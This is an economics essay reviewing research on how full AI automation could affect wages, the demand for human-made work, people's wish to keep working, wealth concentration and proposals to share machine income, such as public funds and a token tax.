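In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) reach a gloomier conclusion than Restrepo, though the two models have more in common than it seems. They rank tasks by complexity, measured by how much compute a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain level, people have to do the rest, and the level rises over time. The economy needs all the tasks, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another.

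Wages rise as automation begins, because machines take over the simple tasks, people concentrate on the others, and each hour of human work becomes more valuable. Later, people crowd into the few tasks that machines still can't do. Eventually there isn't enough of this work for everyone, so some people have to do tasks that machines also do, and everyone's wage equals the cost of having a machine do the same work.

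Wages can rise as automation advances and then fall sharply. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten machines per worker, the wage rises until machines can do about 83% of the tasks, when it peaks at nearly seven times what a machine earns. By the time machines can do 91%, the wage has fallen by about 85% and workers earn the same as machines. The earlier rise would have given workers no warning of the fall.

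At the end of this collapse, the wage is exactly what it was before any automation. Restrepo's proof therefore holds in this example too, since full automation leaves workers no worse off than no automation would. But they earn less than they did when wages were near the peak. Thompson and colleagues make the same point about the real world, where going from no automation to full automation may benefit workers, but it is unclear whether going from today's partial automation to full automation would.

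A zone that preserved today's economy rather than the one before AI would need today's machines. In the example with ten machines per worker, the economy at its peak produced about 8.6 per worker, in units where a machine earns 1 under full automation. Renting the ten machines at that rate would cost 10, so the zone would go bankrupt, as it did when it had to rent land.

Unlike land, machines can be built, and this makes the outcome depend on a race. More machines per worker raise wages as long as there is enough work that only people can do, so wages can keep rising if investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

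- When machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows about 2% a year and wages rise forever.
- When full automation arrives in 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before it is complete. Output later grows 18% a year.
- When it arrives in 5 years, wages collapse after about 3.
- When machines rapidly take over many tasks but can never do some of the others, wages collapse and then start to recover around year 9, once there are enough machines to make people scarce again.

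These cases are illustrations, not forecasts. The 5 and 20 years come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023. In a version with scarce land or minerals, wages peak after about 10 years even in the slow case, and after 25 years people earn no more than machines.

How low the wage falls in the collapse depends on the return on a machine, which Korinek and Suh hold constant in their main model. When they also let machines do research, technology improves so quickly that wages recover and then grow faster and faster. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, thinks we can learn very little from economic theory alone about what full automation would do to wages. That seems right, because we can infer from theory that pay will be tied to the cost of a machine, but not how much that pay will buy.

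A government could also slow automation down to protect wages. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of the 20-year case, a government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would start holding automation back in year 14. Wages would then keep rising instead of collapsing. Output would be only slightly lower at first, but eventually the economy would lose almost all the output it could have had. A modest tax on the much larger output of a fully automated economy could give workers more than slower automation would, provided a government was willing to levy it.

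### A gradual or an abrupt transition

Workers will care about the transition to full automation as well as the result. Restrepo compares a transition in which compute is scarce with one in which compute is plentiful but nobody yet knows how to automate certain tasks.

Suppose an electrician writes quotes, designs circuits and rewires old houses. To do an hour of the electrician's work, a machine needs 5 units of compute for quotes, 50 for design and 1,000 for rewiring. If machines can already do all three tasks but compute is scarce, they take over the quotes first. While electricians are moving out of that work, their pay falls along with the price of compute. It recovers once they have moved to tasks that machines don't do yet, because the growing supply of compute used elsewhere makes those tasks more valuable. Machines start rewiring houses only when an electrician's hour costs as much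 as 1,000 units of compute. Since the two cost the same at that point, electricians' pay doesn't suddenly drop. Total wages across the whole workforce rise throughout.

If compute is plentiful, electricians' pay depends on when somebody invents a robot that can rewire a house. Until then, they may do very well, because only they can do a job that everyone would like to automate. If they earn \$90 an hour and the compute for an hour of rewiring costs \$50, their pay drops to \$50 once the robot works, and they have no other task to move to. Restrepo shows that pay for every skill must drop like this when machines become able to do its last task. Total wages can also fall for a time if a new machine displaces many people without making the economy much more productive.

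An electrician can't know whether a robot that can do the job will arrive next year or in 20 years, and it would be hard to save for both. Restrepo therefore sees how to help workers share these risks as a central policy question. Workers' earnings could differ enormously for a while, because the last few who can do something machines can't may earn far more than they ever did.

Thompson and colleagues think that a shortage of computing power could slow the transition considerably. Microprocessors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Specialised AI chips have kept improving for longer, but Thompson and colleagues expect them to reach the same physical limits. They also cite an analysis which found that, for tasks computer vision could already do, employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if automation got 50% cheaper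 every year.

Some of their other evidence suggests an abrupt transition. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, compared with only a 45-fold gain from more efficient hardware. If machines need only a better algorithm to rewire houses, electricians may have little time to prepare.

Thompson and colleagues expect that some tasks will be automated only once compute gets cheaper, and others only once algorithms improve. In any given year, such an economy could bring little disruption to most occupations but be disastrous for a few.

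### Evidence from twelve countries

Full automation has never happened, so the evidence is about partial automation. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) studied the United States, Japan and ten European countries and concluded that more automation would still raise average wages in all twelve.

They start from the fact that the average wage equals the labour share times output per hour, so pay can rise while the share falls. For any given amount of capital per worker, some labour share makes the wage as high as possible. Reducing the share towards that level would raise output enough to increase the wage, but reducing it further would lower the wage.

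Autor and Kausik estimate that every country in the study is above that point. In the United States, a 1% fall in the labour share (from 60% to 59.4%, for example) would raise the average wage by about 2.4%. They attribute about 16% of the growth in real US wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. In the other countries, where the labour share rose slightly after 1995, they think the rise held wages back. The US estimate is more reliable because it is based on 66 years of data, compared with only about 26 for the others.

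Autor and Kausik note that the average wage can rise while many people's pay falls. They also assume that markets are competitive and that the labour share falls because of new technology or investment. If the share falls because large companies use their market power to keep prices high and pay low, they would expect wages to fall. Economists still disagree about how much of the recent US decline is due to market power, as the earlier figures showed.

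Another problem is that the estimates depend on the units used to measure capital. They rely mainly on the logarithm of capital per hour of work, measured in dollars or euros. American workers have a few hundred dollars of capital for each hour they work in a year, so the logarithm is positive. If capital were measured in thousands of dollars, the figure would be less than one, its logarithm would be negative, and the formula would imply that a lower labour share reduces wages. The choice of units shouldn't affect a finding about wages, so the 2.4% and the 16% deserve little weight. The more general point, that wages can rise while the labour share falls, doesn't depend on these estimates.

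*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches the same general conclusion with a different model. Under its preferred assumptions, AI raises wages but lowers the labour share, because output rises faster than pay. But when AI becomes a perfect substitute for labour, wages fall. Full automation as Restrepo defines it is much closer to that case than anything in the historical data.

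Autor and Kausik's own theory also gives a reason not to extrapolate. If the amount of capital per worker stays the same and the labour share falls to zero, the wage falls to zero too. In Restrepo's model, workers keep their wage as the labour share disappears only because compute never stops growing.

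## Jobs where a person is preferred, and people who want to keep working

The wage ceiling described in the last section exists because buyers can switch to a machine that does the same job. It wouldn't apply where buyers want a person. Concert-goers pay to see singers whose recordings they can hear at home for almost nothing, and many people would object if a program sent them to prison, however fair its sentences were. The human premium is the extra that buyers pay because a person did the work. If it is large enough, people could earn a living from work that machines do better and more cheaply. They would also have to want those jobs, which is less certain if they no longer need the money.

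### Three limits to automation

The economist Daniel Susskind asks what paid work would be left if machines could do every economically useful task more productively than people. He finds three limits to automation. General equilibrium limits apply to work that is cheaper to leave to people because machines are worth more elsewhere. This is comparative advantage again, and Susskind agrees that it doesn't guarantee a living wage. Preference limits apply to work that buyers want from a person. Moral limits apply to work that people think machines shouldn't do, even if machines would do it better.

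Chess is a good example of a preference limit. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, world champion Garry Kasparov argued that a person working with a computer would still beat a computer alone. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself the game in a day and beat the best existing chess program, and it is no longer clear that a human partner adds anything. Yet by 2022 human chess was more popular than it had been for decades, because spectators enjoy watching people push their limits.

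How much care work will stay with people is harder to predict. Susskind distinguishes understanding what someone feels from feeling it too. Machines are already good at understanding, so people have an advantage mainly with customers who want someone to share their feelings, such as a dying patient in need of company. He also thinks professionals overestimate how much their clients want a personal touch. Shoppers have accepted automated checkouts in place of friendly cashiers, and many taxpayers now use software instead of an accountant.

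How long a moral limit on using machines lasts depends on the reason for it. People who want a human judge because human judges make fewer mistakes lose that reason once machines make fewer. Better machines don't answer the objection of people who believe that only a human has the standing to condemn someone, but Susskind expects even them to waver as the gap in results grows. Preferences can also change, and he can imagine listeners valuing a piece of music because no person could have written it.

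### What buyers pay for a human origin

People often say they would pay for human work. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), a survey about creative work, 72.9% of respondents said they were willing to pay more for something a person had made than for an AI equivalent. But saying this does not commit anyone to paying more. *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (Porter, 2025) describes research by the economist Martin Abel and his colleague Reed Johnson, who concluded that many consumers "seem unwilling to put their money where their beliefs are".

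Labels change how people judge art. Columbia Business School describes experiments with 28 images, half of them lesser-known works by famous artists such as Gauguin and Warhol, and half made by AI in similar styles. Participants generally couldn't tell which were which, even when they felt sure they could, so differences in their judgements would have to come from the label. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that people valued work more highly when the label said a person had made it. They marked work down even if AI had only helped a human artist, but they gave those artists more credit if they had first seen what AI produced by itself.

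The most direct test with real money found no human premium. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports three studies with 1,025 people in the United States. In the first, 296 people designed simple computer games. Each started with a plain version of a game like Tetris or Pong and sent an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions for improving it. In the second, 180 game developers, graphic designers and other professionals did the same. An AI also designed games by itself, but it sent the same coding agent only one message and could not try out the result.

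Participants in the first study, and another 549 people in the third, then said how much they would pay to play a redesigned game instead of the plain one for at least a minute, under payment rules that gave them a reason to answer honestly. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human ones. Players also offered less for the professionals' games than for the AI's, and they rated the AI's games as more creative. Before seeing the AI's idea, the amateur designers had expected their own games to earn 9 cents more than the AI's, and the professionals had expected 17 cents more. Once they read the AI's idea, they expected its game to earn more than their own.

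The AI's lead was 6.8 cents among players who didn't know who had designed each game and 6.0 cents among those who did, a difference that could easily be chance. Knowing that their money would go to the human designer also made no difference.

The result is less precise than it looks. Conlon and Schwardmann report a p-value of 0.79 for the difference of 0.8 cents, which implies a margin of error of roughly 6 cents either way. So there could still be a human premium of 6 or 7 cents, enough to cancel the AI's lead. The "human" games also involved little human work, since an AI wrote all the code and the typical amateur contributed about 60 words of instructions. That gave little reason to expect a bond between artist and audience. But a lot of paid work also creates little bond between maker and buyer, since few people know or care who designed, for example, their toaster.

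People may pay more for human-made things partly because they want what others can't have. Velikov's *What Will Be Scarce?* summarises an experiment by the economist Alex Imas and a co-author in which exclusivity added 44% to the value of human-made art but only 21% to the value of AI-generated art. A plausible reason for the difference is that a machine can always make another similar piece.

An experiment planned in Britain and Germany should measure the premium better. Under its plan, *Valuing AI Art* (2026), each bidder will get £12 to spend in a series of ten auctions of either art prints or mugs with haikus on them. Each bidder will see only human work or only AI work, and will know which. The researchers are choosing items whose origin people can't guess, and matching the human and AI sets on what people would pay without knowing the origin. If the human items still attract higher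 bids, the label is the likely reason.

### When the person is the product

Restrepo thinks that enough compute can make up for anything a machine lacks. He asks whether the lack of "the human touch" would be enough for parents to keep a sick child from an AI that used vast amounts of compute to diagnose and treat the illness. He asks the same about an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired.

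This argument is persuasive for medicine, because patients mostly want to get better, but it doesn't work for sport. Thompson and colleagues reply that compute could hardly replace athletes, because sport gets its value from human struggle and achievement. A robot that ran 100 metres in five seconds wouldn't make the Olympic final any less interesting. For work like this, the compute needed to match a person ($\alpha$ in Restrepo's model) is infinite by definition, since no amount of compute turns a machine into a person.

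Thompson and colleagues don't think this undermines Restrepo's account of growth, because an economy can grow without limit even if machines do only some of the tasks. But it could make a big difference to wages. The earlier example had 100 workers, 10,000 units of compute and a wage of 1. If all 100 now do work that buyers will accept only from a person, and buyers spend 5% of total income on it, the workers share about 526 units, or 5.3 each. If compute grows tenfold, their wage does too, and the labour share stays at 5% instead of falling towards zero.

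It is unclear whether buyers would keep spending 5% as they got richer, but there is some reason for optimism. Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that people with rising incomes shift their spending towards health care, entertainment and education, and Velikov cites an estimate that income matters about three times as much as prices in such shifts. However, someone who spends more on health care may want better health rather than more time with a nurse, and the extra money could then go to machines.

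Imas, in *Someday we will all be artists*, is more confident. He expects demand to move towards live performance, handmade furniture and other things whose value depends on who made them, until most people do work that we would now call art or craft. As part of his evidence, he describes falling for the music of the band Geese and immediately starting to read everything he could find about its members. He also points to photography, which took clients away from many portrait painters but pushed other painters towards Impressionism and what followed it. He writes that more people make a living as artists today than ever before. However, the population is also far larger, and the comparison doesn't show what happened to the portrait painters.

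Live music is doing well. Fortune (2026) reports that a record 159 million people went to a show by the concert company Live Nation in 2025. But one singer can fill a stadium, so a lot of spending on live music can support relatively few musicians. A commenter on Imas's essay predicted that more people would make art while fewer would get lasting recognition as artists. If so, the average wage of 5.3 in the example might hide a few people earning fortunes and a great many earning almost nothing.

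Cafés employ more people than stadium tours do, so Starbucks may be a better guide for ordinary workers. According to MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026), the company tried to run its shops with fewer staff and more automation, decided this was a mistake and is now hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive said that handwritten notes on cups persuaded customers to stay longer, but he also credited ceramic cups and better seats, which don't show a preference for human workers.

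Sellers also have an incentive to lie about who did the work. In the computer game experiment, players who weren't told who designed a game put the chance that it was a person at 59.3% for the AI's games and 58.2% for the human ones. Buyers who can't tell the difference have to trust the label. That favours work customers can watch someone do, such as waiting at tables or playing the violin, over work delivered as a file.

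### Checking the machines and answering for them

People who can't compete with machines at making things might still check what the machines make. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that growth will be limited mainly by people's ability to check AI's work. The cost of having AI do a task keeps falling, but checking the result takes a person's time and experience, which don't get much cheaper. The gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. They expect companies to have people decide what they want, machines do it, and people check the result and take responsibility for it. In MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), Catalini predicts that people will be "valued for our ability to steer and stand behind what is created".

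Catalini and colleagues themselves consider this arrangement unstable. People learn to judge work by doing it, so a company that automates its junior jobs has nobody to train as future checkers. Mines have a similar problem when new controllers have never driven a truck. Senior staff turn what they know into training data for the systems that will replace them. Companies may also skip the checks, because they keep the savings while other people bear much of the risk.

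Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI produces false confidence, because the systems may share the same blind spots. That is a good reason to keep people involved now, but a weak reason to expect them to stay involved forever. Human checkers also share blind spots, and they get tired. Developers could build checkers that fail in different ways from the systems they check. Programs already check formal mathematical proofs more reliably than people do, and full automation would, by definition, include every other kind of checking.

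People may be paid to take responsibility for results long after they have stopped being paid to check them. When a bridge collapses, people want someone who can pay compensation, lose a licence or go to prison. But compensation requires capital, not labour. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to sell insurance for what AI produces, and most of the profits would presumably go to whoever puts up the money. An engineer who approves a design that only a machine can check is paid for little more than being willing to take the blame. The law could require an engineer's signature, as it does in some professions today. The job would then depend on one of Susskind's moral limits and last only as long as voters and courts wanted it to.

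Deciding what machines should do is probably the part of the work that people will keep longest, because they will always have their own wants. But most people will do this as customers or owners, and customers aren't paid for knowing what they want.

### Who would stay without needing the money

Some people would want to work even if they didn't have to. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, conducted in June and July 2026. Jacobs works at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. He asked people how important various aspects of work were to them and sorted 6,224 of them by what they rated highest. He also asked what they would do with their time if they lost their job and received a basic income, and let them choose more than one activity.

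| What matters most about work | Share of workers | Would refuse 120% of their pay to quit | Would look for paid work or start a business | Would volunteer or care for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, learning or contributing to society | 33% | 23% | 46% | 57% |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 14% | 39% | 46% |
| Belonging and company | 23% | 17% | 46% | 51% |
| Status and recognition | 17% | 17% | 55% | 45% |

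The motives hardly vary with income. Purpose comes first for 32% of people in low-income households and 34% in high-income ones. They vary more between countries. Pay comes first for 38% of the Americans but only 19% of the Danes, who have a much more generous welfare state. Perhaps people think less about pay when they feel secure, although a comparison of four countries can't establish that.

The 26% probably understates how many people work mainly for money. Almost a third of the people in the table rated two or three motives equally highly. Jacobs broke each tie in favour of the motive that fewer workers rated that highly, which often put people who gave pay the top rating in another group. He reports that analyses without this rule gave consistent results.

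The third column comes from a question in which Jacobs asked workers whether they would quit their job for a guaranteed income, with their benefits protected. The offer started at 60% of their current pay and rose in steps to 120%. Slightly more than half said they would leave for 80% of their pay, and about three quarters for 100%. One in five would stay even if offered 120%. That share was 29% in India, where the online sample was largely urban graduates, and between 16% and 18% in the other three countries.

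The fifth of workers who turned down 120% of their pay don't necessarily love their jobs. Even among those who care most about pay, 14% refused that offer, which makes no sense if pay is all they want. Some may have hoped for a promotion or doubted that the income would last. Jacobs argues that career prospects can't be the whole explanation, because workers under 30, who have the most pay rises ahead of them, asked for the least. Caring about purpose also makes surprisingly little difference to how much people wanted. Among people who accepted one of the offers, those who care most about purpose wanted about 78% of their pay on average, compared with 76% for those who care most about money. The gap grows to 5 or 6 percentage points once the analysis allows for people who refused every offer. The offers began at 60% of pay, so the survey can't show how many people would have left for less.

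Workers who thought AI was likely to replace them wanted less money to quit. They may have felt they had less to lose, or pessimism may lead people both to expect to lose their jobs and to accept low offers. Jacobs says the survey can't separate these explanations.

Plans for life after work varied with what people cared about most. Of those who care most about pay, 79% would spend at least some of their time on leisure, and only 11% would look for another full-time job. People who care most about status were the keenest to find other paid work or start a business, which may be why they accepted the least money to give up their current jobs. The differences are smaller than they first appear, though. Even among people who care most about pay, 46% would volunteer or look after someone.

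Hypothetical answers like these can't show what people would do or how they would feel after six months at home. They may watch television instead of volunteering as they planned, or be happy when they expected to be bored. The question about quitting is also about quitting alone, while friends still work and strangers at parties still ask what you do. If nearly everyone stopped working, people would have more company during the day and might look for status elsewhere.

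The fifth who would stay also need an employer willing to keep them, and their enthusiasm could lower wages for everyone else. Of the people who designed games for Conlon and Schwardmann, 87.5% at least moderately enjoyed it, and 71.5% would pay for a personal link to their own game. Art, sport and care are among the fields where buyers are most likely to want a person, but they also attract people who would do the work for very little. A musician who needs the money, for example, has to compete with others who play for fun.

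### What people did with real money

A trial of unconditional cash gives some idea of what people do when they actually receive money without having to work for it. Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues studied 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois who received \$1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group of 2,000 people who received \$50 a month. The larger payments increased the average household's income by about 40%. People who received them worked between one and two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Of the other ways they spent their time, leisure increased the most. The researchers found no sign that people used the money to move to better jobs.

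Three quarters of workers told Jacobs that they would leave their jobs for their full pay, and the small reduction in hours doesn't contradict that. Those workers would have had to quit to get the money, while people in the trial could keep both the payments and their wages. The trial's \$12,000 a year is also hard to live on, and everyone knew the payments would end, so quitting would have been rash. Nobody has run a trial that gave a large group of people their full pay for life, and the cost makes one unlikely. The trial is a reason for some caution about how many people would turn to volunteering, but participants gained only an hour or two of free time a week, which is too little to prove much.

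### Whether anyone would be missed

Jacobs concludes that a basic income may be necessary if AI takes people's jobs, but that it might not replace what work gave them besides money. Restrepo ends with a similar worry, writing that work gave people the sense that they would be missed. If half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but under full automation "we would not be missed". In the earlier example, if half of the 100 workers stop, output falls by 25% with 100 units of compute but by only about 0.5% with 10,000.

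The economy needs accountants, but it can nearly always do without any particular one. When one quits, total output barely changes and the firm soon hires another. But a ten-year-old needs her own father and would not accept a replacement, however well qualified. Even if machines did all the cooking, driving and help with homework, she would lose something irreplaceable if he left. In that sense, most people are already needed more at home than at work, and full automation wouldn't change that.

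It could weaken such ties, though. People often stay close because they are useful to one another. They drive their parents to the doctor, lend tools to neighbours and listen to friends' troubles. Restrepo describes his tireless AI therapist as competing with human therapists, but it would also compete with friends. If machines meet all these practical needs, people may see less of one another even if they love one another as much as before.

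Communities can replace some of what people get from work. Jacobs argues that people with free time and a guaranteed income can put more effort into family, friends and local life, which makes up for part of the company they had at work. He thinks purpose is harder to replace, because it comes from doing the work itself. Volunteering may not replace it, because volunteers can become unnecessary in the same way as workers. If a machine can pack the parcels at a food bank, the people who pack them now are no longer needed there, though visitors may still be glad to see them. Thompson and colleagues suggest that AI might provide other tasks that people find fulfilling. Such tasks might well be absorbing, but people would probably not feel needed if they knew that someone had invented the tasks for their benefit.

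Coaching a children's football team or running a choir looks more promising. The children want a coach who cares whether they turn up, and a choir consists of people singing together. These roles already exist, mostly unpaid, and many retired people and full-time parents build their lives around roles like them. But not everyone has a family or finds a choir. A job gives people, including those with nobody at home, colleagues who notice when they don't come in.

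For people who have such ties, being needed by a few people who know them could replace much of the purpose they found in a job. It wouldn't replace the income or the bargaining power. The ten-year-old can't pay her father's rent, and the fact that she would miss him gives him no leverage over a company or government.

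## Living from ownership instead of wages

A household that can't live on wages has to live on what it owns or on what others transfer to it. Its income is

$$\text{income} = \text{wages} + (\text{return} \times \text{assets}) + \text{transfers}$$

In Restrepo's fully automated economy, wages become a tiny part of total income, so a household's standard of living depends mostly on its assets and the transfers it receives. People who own part of a data centre or an ore truck almost always do so through shares in the company that owns it, often held in a pension plan.

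### Who owns what now

US households and nonprofit organisations had a net worth (what they own minus what they owe) of \$195.9 trillion in mid-2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Recent Developments* (2026). They held \$74.0 trillion in shares, counting those in mutual funds and some pension plans, and \$49.8 trillion in homes.

The richest 1% of U.S. households held 32.5% of household wealth, the largest share since records began in 1989, according to *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026). The next 9% held 36.4%, the next 40% held 28.8%, and the bottom half held 2.3%. Wealth is also becoming more unequal within the top 1%. *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that households in the top 0.1% average more than \$200 million. Their wealth has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top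 1% grew by 68%.

Shares matter most here because companies own most of the machines and compute. Share ownership is even more concentrated than wealth in general. Peck and Phillips (2026) report in *AI wealth effect* that the top 1% own 51% of shares and mutual funds, while the bottom half own less than 1%. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) puts the bottom half's holdings at 1.1% in the previous quarter.

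Mortgaged homes make up most of what the bottom half owns. Beren notes that the bottom half's share of wealth fell from 4.1% in 1992 to below 1% after the housing crash. Homes are a poor hedge against automation because their prices depend partly on what buyers earn at work.

These figures have two weaknesses. The Federal Reserve surveys household wealth in detail only every three years and projects the most recent quarters, according to its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*. The figures also leave out Social Security, the US public pension, which is worth a lot to poorer households. But payroll taxes fund most of Social Security, so it is largely a claim on other people's wages.

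Suppose the 100 people in the earlier example own compute in the same proportions as Americans own shares. With 10,000 units of compute, everyone earns a wage of 1. The richest person gets another 5,100 from owning compute, while the 50 people in the bottom half share about 100, an average of 2 each. Their average income is therefore about 3, compared with about 1 when there were only 100 units. Even a tiny stake can triple someone's income if growth is large enough, but people who own nothing still get 1.

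### A million dollars for every adult

Retirement planners often assume that people can spend about 4% of their savings each year without running out. At that rate, replacing \$40,000 a year takes \$1 million:

$$\frac{\$40{,}000}{0.04} = \$1{,}000{,}000$$

For each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States to own \$1 million, they would need \$270 trillion in total, 38% more than the country's entire household net worth of \$195.9 trillion. Dividing that net worth equally would give each adult about \$726,000, which at 4% pays \$29,000 a year. Even this overstates the income people could spend, because it counts homes, which save their owners rent but don't give them money for food. Without homes and their mortgages, each adult would have about \$593,000, which pays \$23,700 a year.

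The distribution is a much bigger obstacle than the total. The bottom half's 2.3% comes to at most \$33,000 per adult, which would pay about \$1,300 a year. But the total grew 8.4% a year between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. At that pace it would pass \$270 trillion in about four years, although inflation would have raised the \$40,000 target by then.

Full automation might also raise the return on assets. If people could safely spend 10% of their assets each year, \$400,000 would replace an income of \$40,000 a year, but the bottom half's \$33,000 would provide only \$3,300.

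### Saving up before wages fall

Workers could try to buy enough assets to live on while they still earn a wage. Their savings in pension plans and bank accounts also help finance automation. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation can continue without that money. If automation lowers wages too early, it could stall because workers would have less savings to help fund it.

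Their model has human labour, physical capital and artificial labour, which does tasks like a worker but which people can own and build more of. A fixed fraction of each kind of income goes into savings. Breakaway is the point at which

$$\sigma_K Y_K + \sigma_\Lambda Y_\Lambda \ge I$$

Here $Y_K$ is the income from physical capital, $Y_\Lambda$ is the income from artificial labour, and each $\sigma$ is the fraction saved. $I$ is the investment needed to maintain the machines and keep extending automation.

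In a hypothetical economy that produces 100, workers get 40 and save 10% of it, or 4, while owners get 60 and save 30%, or 18. If further automation costs 20, owners can't pay for it without workers' savings. Suppose automation still advances, output slips to 98 and workers' share falls to 20%. Owners then get 78.4 and save 23.5. Even if the cost of further automation has risen to 22, they can pay for it by themselves, although the economy has shrunk. Edhan and Hellman prove that this can happen in their model, so breakaway, when owners no longer need workers' savings to fund automation, doesn't guarantee that automation is making a country richer.

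Breakaway can also happen while many tasks still need people, and wages may rise or fall afterwards. In the paper's main case, adding artificial labour lowers total labour income if the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is above $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is physical capital's share of income. The elasticity measures how readily employers swap one for the other. If $\alpha$ is one third, the threshold is 3. At that elasticity, a 1% rise in the cost of people relative to machines makes employers reduce the ratio of people to machines by 3%.

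Workers won't all lose their chance to save at the same time. Edhan and Hellman treat a job as a bundle of core tasks that survives as long as at least one task needs a person. If each job has five core tasks and machines can do 90% of all tasks, about 41% of jobs survive. If machines can do 99%, only 5% of jobs survive. Total labour income can then shrink towards zero while average pay in the surviving jobs rises. The last people with jobs could save a great deal while most others can't save anything.

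The model tracks savings by type of income, not by household, so it can't show who would accumulate enough. At a 5% return after inflation, a worker who earns \$60,000 and saves a tenth of it needs about 46 years to reach \$1 million, while someone who earns \$250,000 and saves \$100,000 a year needs just over eight. In the fastest of Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages collapse after about three years. By then the first worker would have saved \$19,000, which pays about \$760 a year. A 60-year-old with a full pension plan may already have enough, while a 22-year-old with student debt has almost no chance of saving enough.

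Buying shares in AI companies now is not an easy solution either. Krishna Guha, an economist at the investment bank Evercore ISI, told Peck and Phillips that expected earnings from AI have already raised share prices enormously. People who buy now pay for those expected profits up front, and they earn extra returns only if AI turns out more profitable than the market expects.

Workers' savings may lose their value to investors before the savings run out. Edhan and Hellman find that investors who foresee falling wages may start relying less on workers' savings while that money is still useful to them. This finding assumes that outside money costs a company more than using its own profits, which is often true. Workers could still buy shares from existing owners, but companies would have less reason to offer them good terms.

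### Five ways to share the income

If most people can't save enough, they'll depend on someone sharing the income from machines with them. The main proposals differ in who pays, who decides and how people could lose the money.

| Method | Who pays | Who decides | How people could lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from general taxes | Companies, owners or shoppers, depending on the tax | The legislature, usually every year | A budget cut, or companies moving profits abroad |
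| Public fund with dividends | Whoever fills the fund, then its investments | Trustees choose investments; legislators usually set the payout | Legislators spend the returns on something else, or markets fall |
| Public compute | Taxpayers who build it, or companies that must hand some over | The agency that allocates it | New rules on access, or chips that nobody replaces |
| Tax on AI use | Users through higher prices, sellers through lower profits | The legislature and the tax authority | Repeal, exemptions or avoidance |
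| Workers' shares | Existing owners, or workers who accept lower pay | Companies, unless the law requires it | The company fails, or workers sell |

Tax-funded cash payments are the easiest option to start, because governments already know how to send people money. Paying every US adult \$40,000 a year would cost \$10.8 trillion, about a third of GDP. That share would be smaller if automation made the economy much larger, but governments would have to find new things to tax.

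A public fund spreads ownership as well as income, but someone has to supply its assets. If a US fund acquired a tenth of the \$74 trillion in shares that households hold, a 4% payout would give each adult about \$1,100 a year. To pay each adult \$40,000 at the same payout rate, the fund would need to be larger than all household wealth today. The best time to start one is therefore before the assets become much more valuable.

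Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in 2024 that everyone might get a share of a future model's compute, which they could use, sell or donate. People would then own something producers need, but chips become obsolete within years and the price of compute tends to fall, so a fixed quantity would soon be worth little. A right to a percentage of all capacity, such as 1% divided among everyone, would hold its value better. However, someone would have to keep paying for new chips, and the agency in charge could change the terms.

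Paolo Natali argues in The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* that displaced workers should own the capital that replaced them, because a cheque can't replace the identity their work gave them. He thinks AI may eliminate jobs before the people in them see themselves as a group that could organise. If so, it is hard to see how they would win that ownership. A scheme for displaced workers would also exclude carers, people who were already out of work, and young people who had never been hired.

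Workers who own shares in their employer can lose their jobs and savings together. Employees of United Airlines took pay cuts in 1994 in exchange for 55% of the company, which went bankrupt in 2002. Shares in a broad mix of companies would be safer.

### Taxes on AI use

Governments that rely on taxing work will have less to tax. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, reproduce a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the most revenue that taxes on work can raise, as a share of GDP. If $s$ is the labour share, the maximum is

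$$\frac{s}{1 + \varepsilon s}$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how much taxable work shrinks in response to the tax. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a labour share of 60% allows at most 46% of GDP. A labour share of 10% allows only 9.5%.

An alternative is to tax AI companies' profits, but multinationals can transfer their software to affiliates in low-tax countries and book the profits there. Irwin and colleagues instead propose a token tax. Tokens are the pieces of text that language models read and write, and AI companies already bill for them. With a 10% tax, a company that charges \$1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. The tax would go to the country where people use the model, so countries without AI companies or data centres would get revenue too.

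Under a token tax, AI companies can misreport their tokens, so the cloud company that runs the model would check the count. It would first compare the reported number with what it can observe from outside. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the model's inner workings. The same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others, so the tax rates would have to allow for the difference.

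Irwin and colleagues compare this with other "robot taxes", which aim to stop the tax system favouring machines over workers. A levy on companies that lay people off because of automation is hard to audit, because someone has to decide why each person lost their job. A tax on the number of calculations is easy to audit, but they think it would discourage innovation more.

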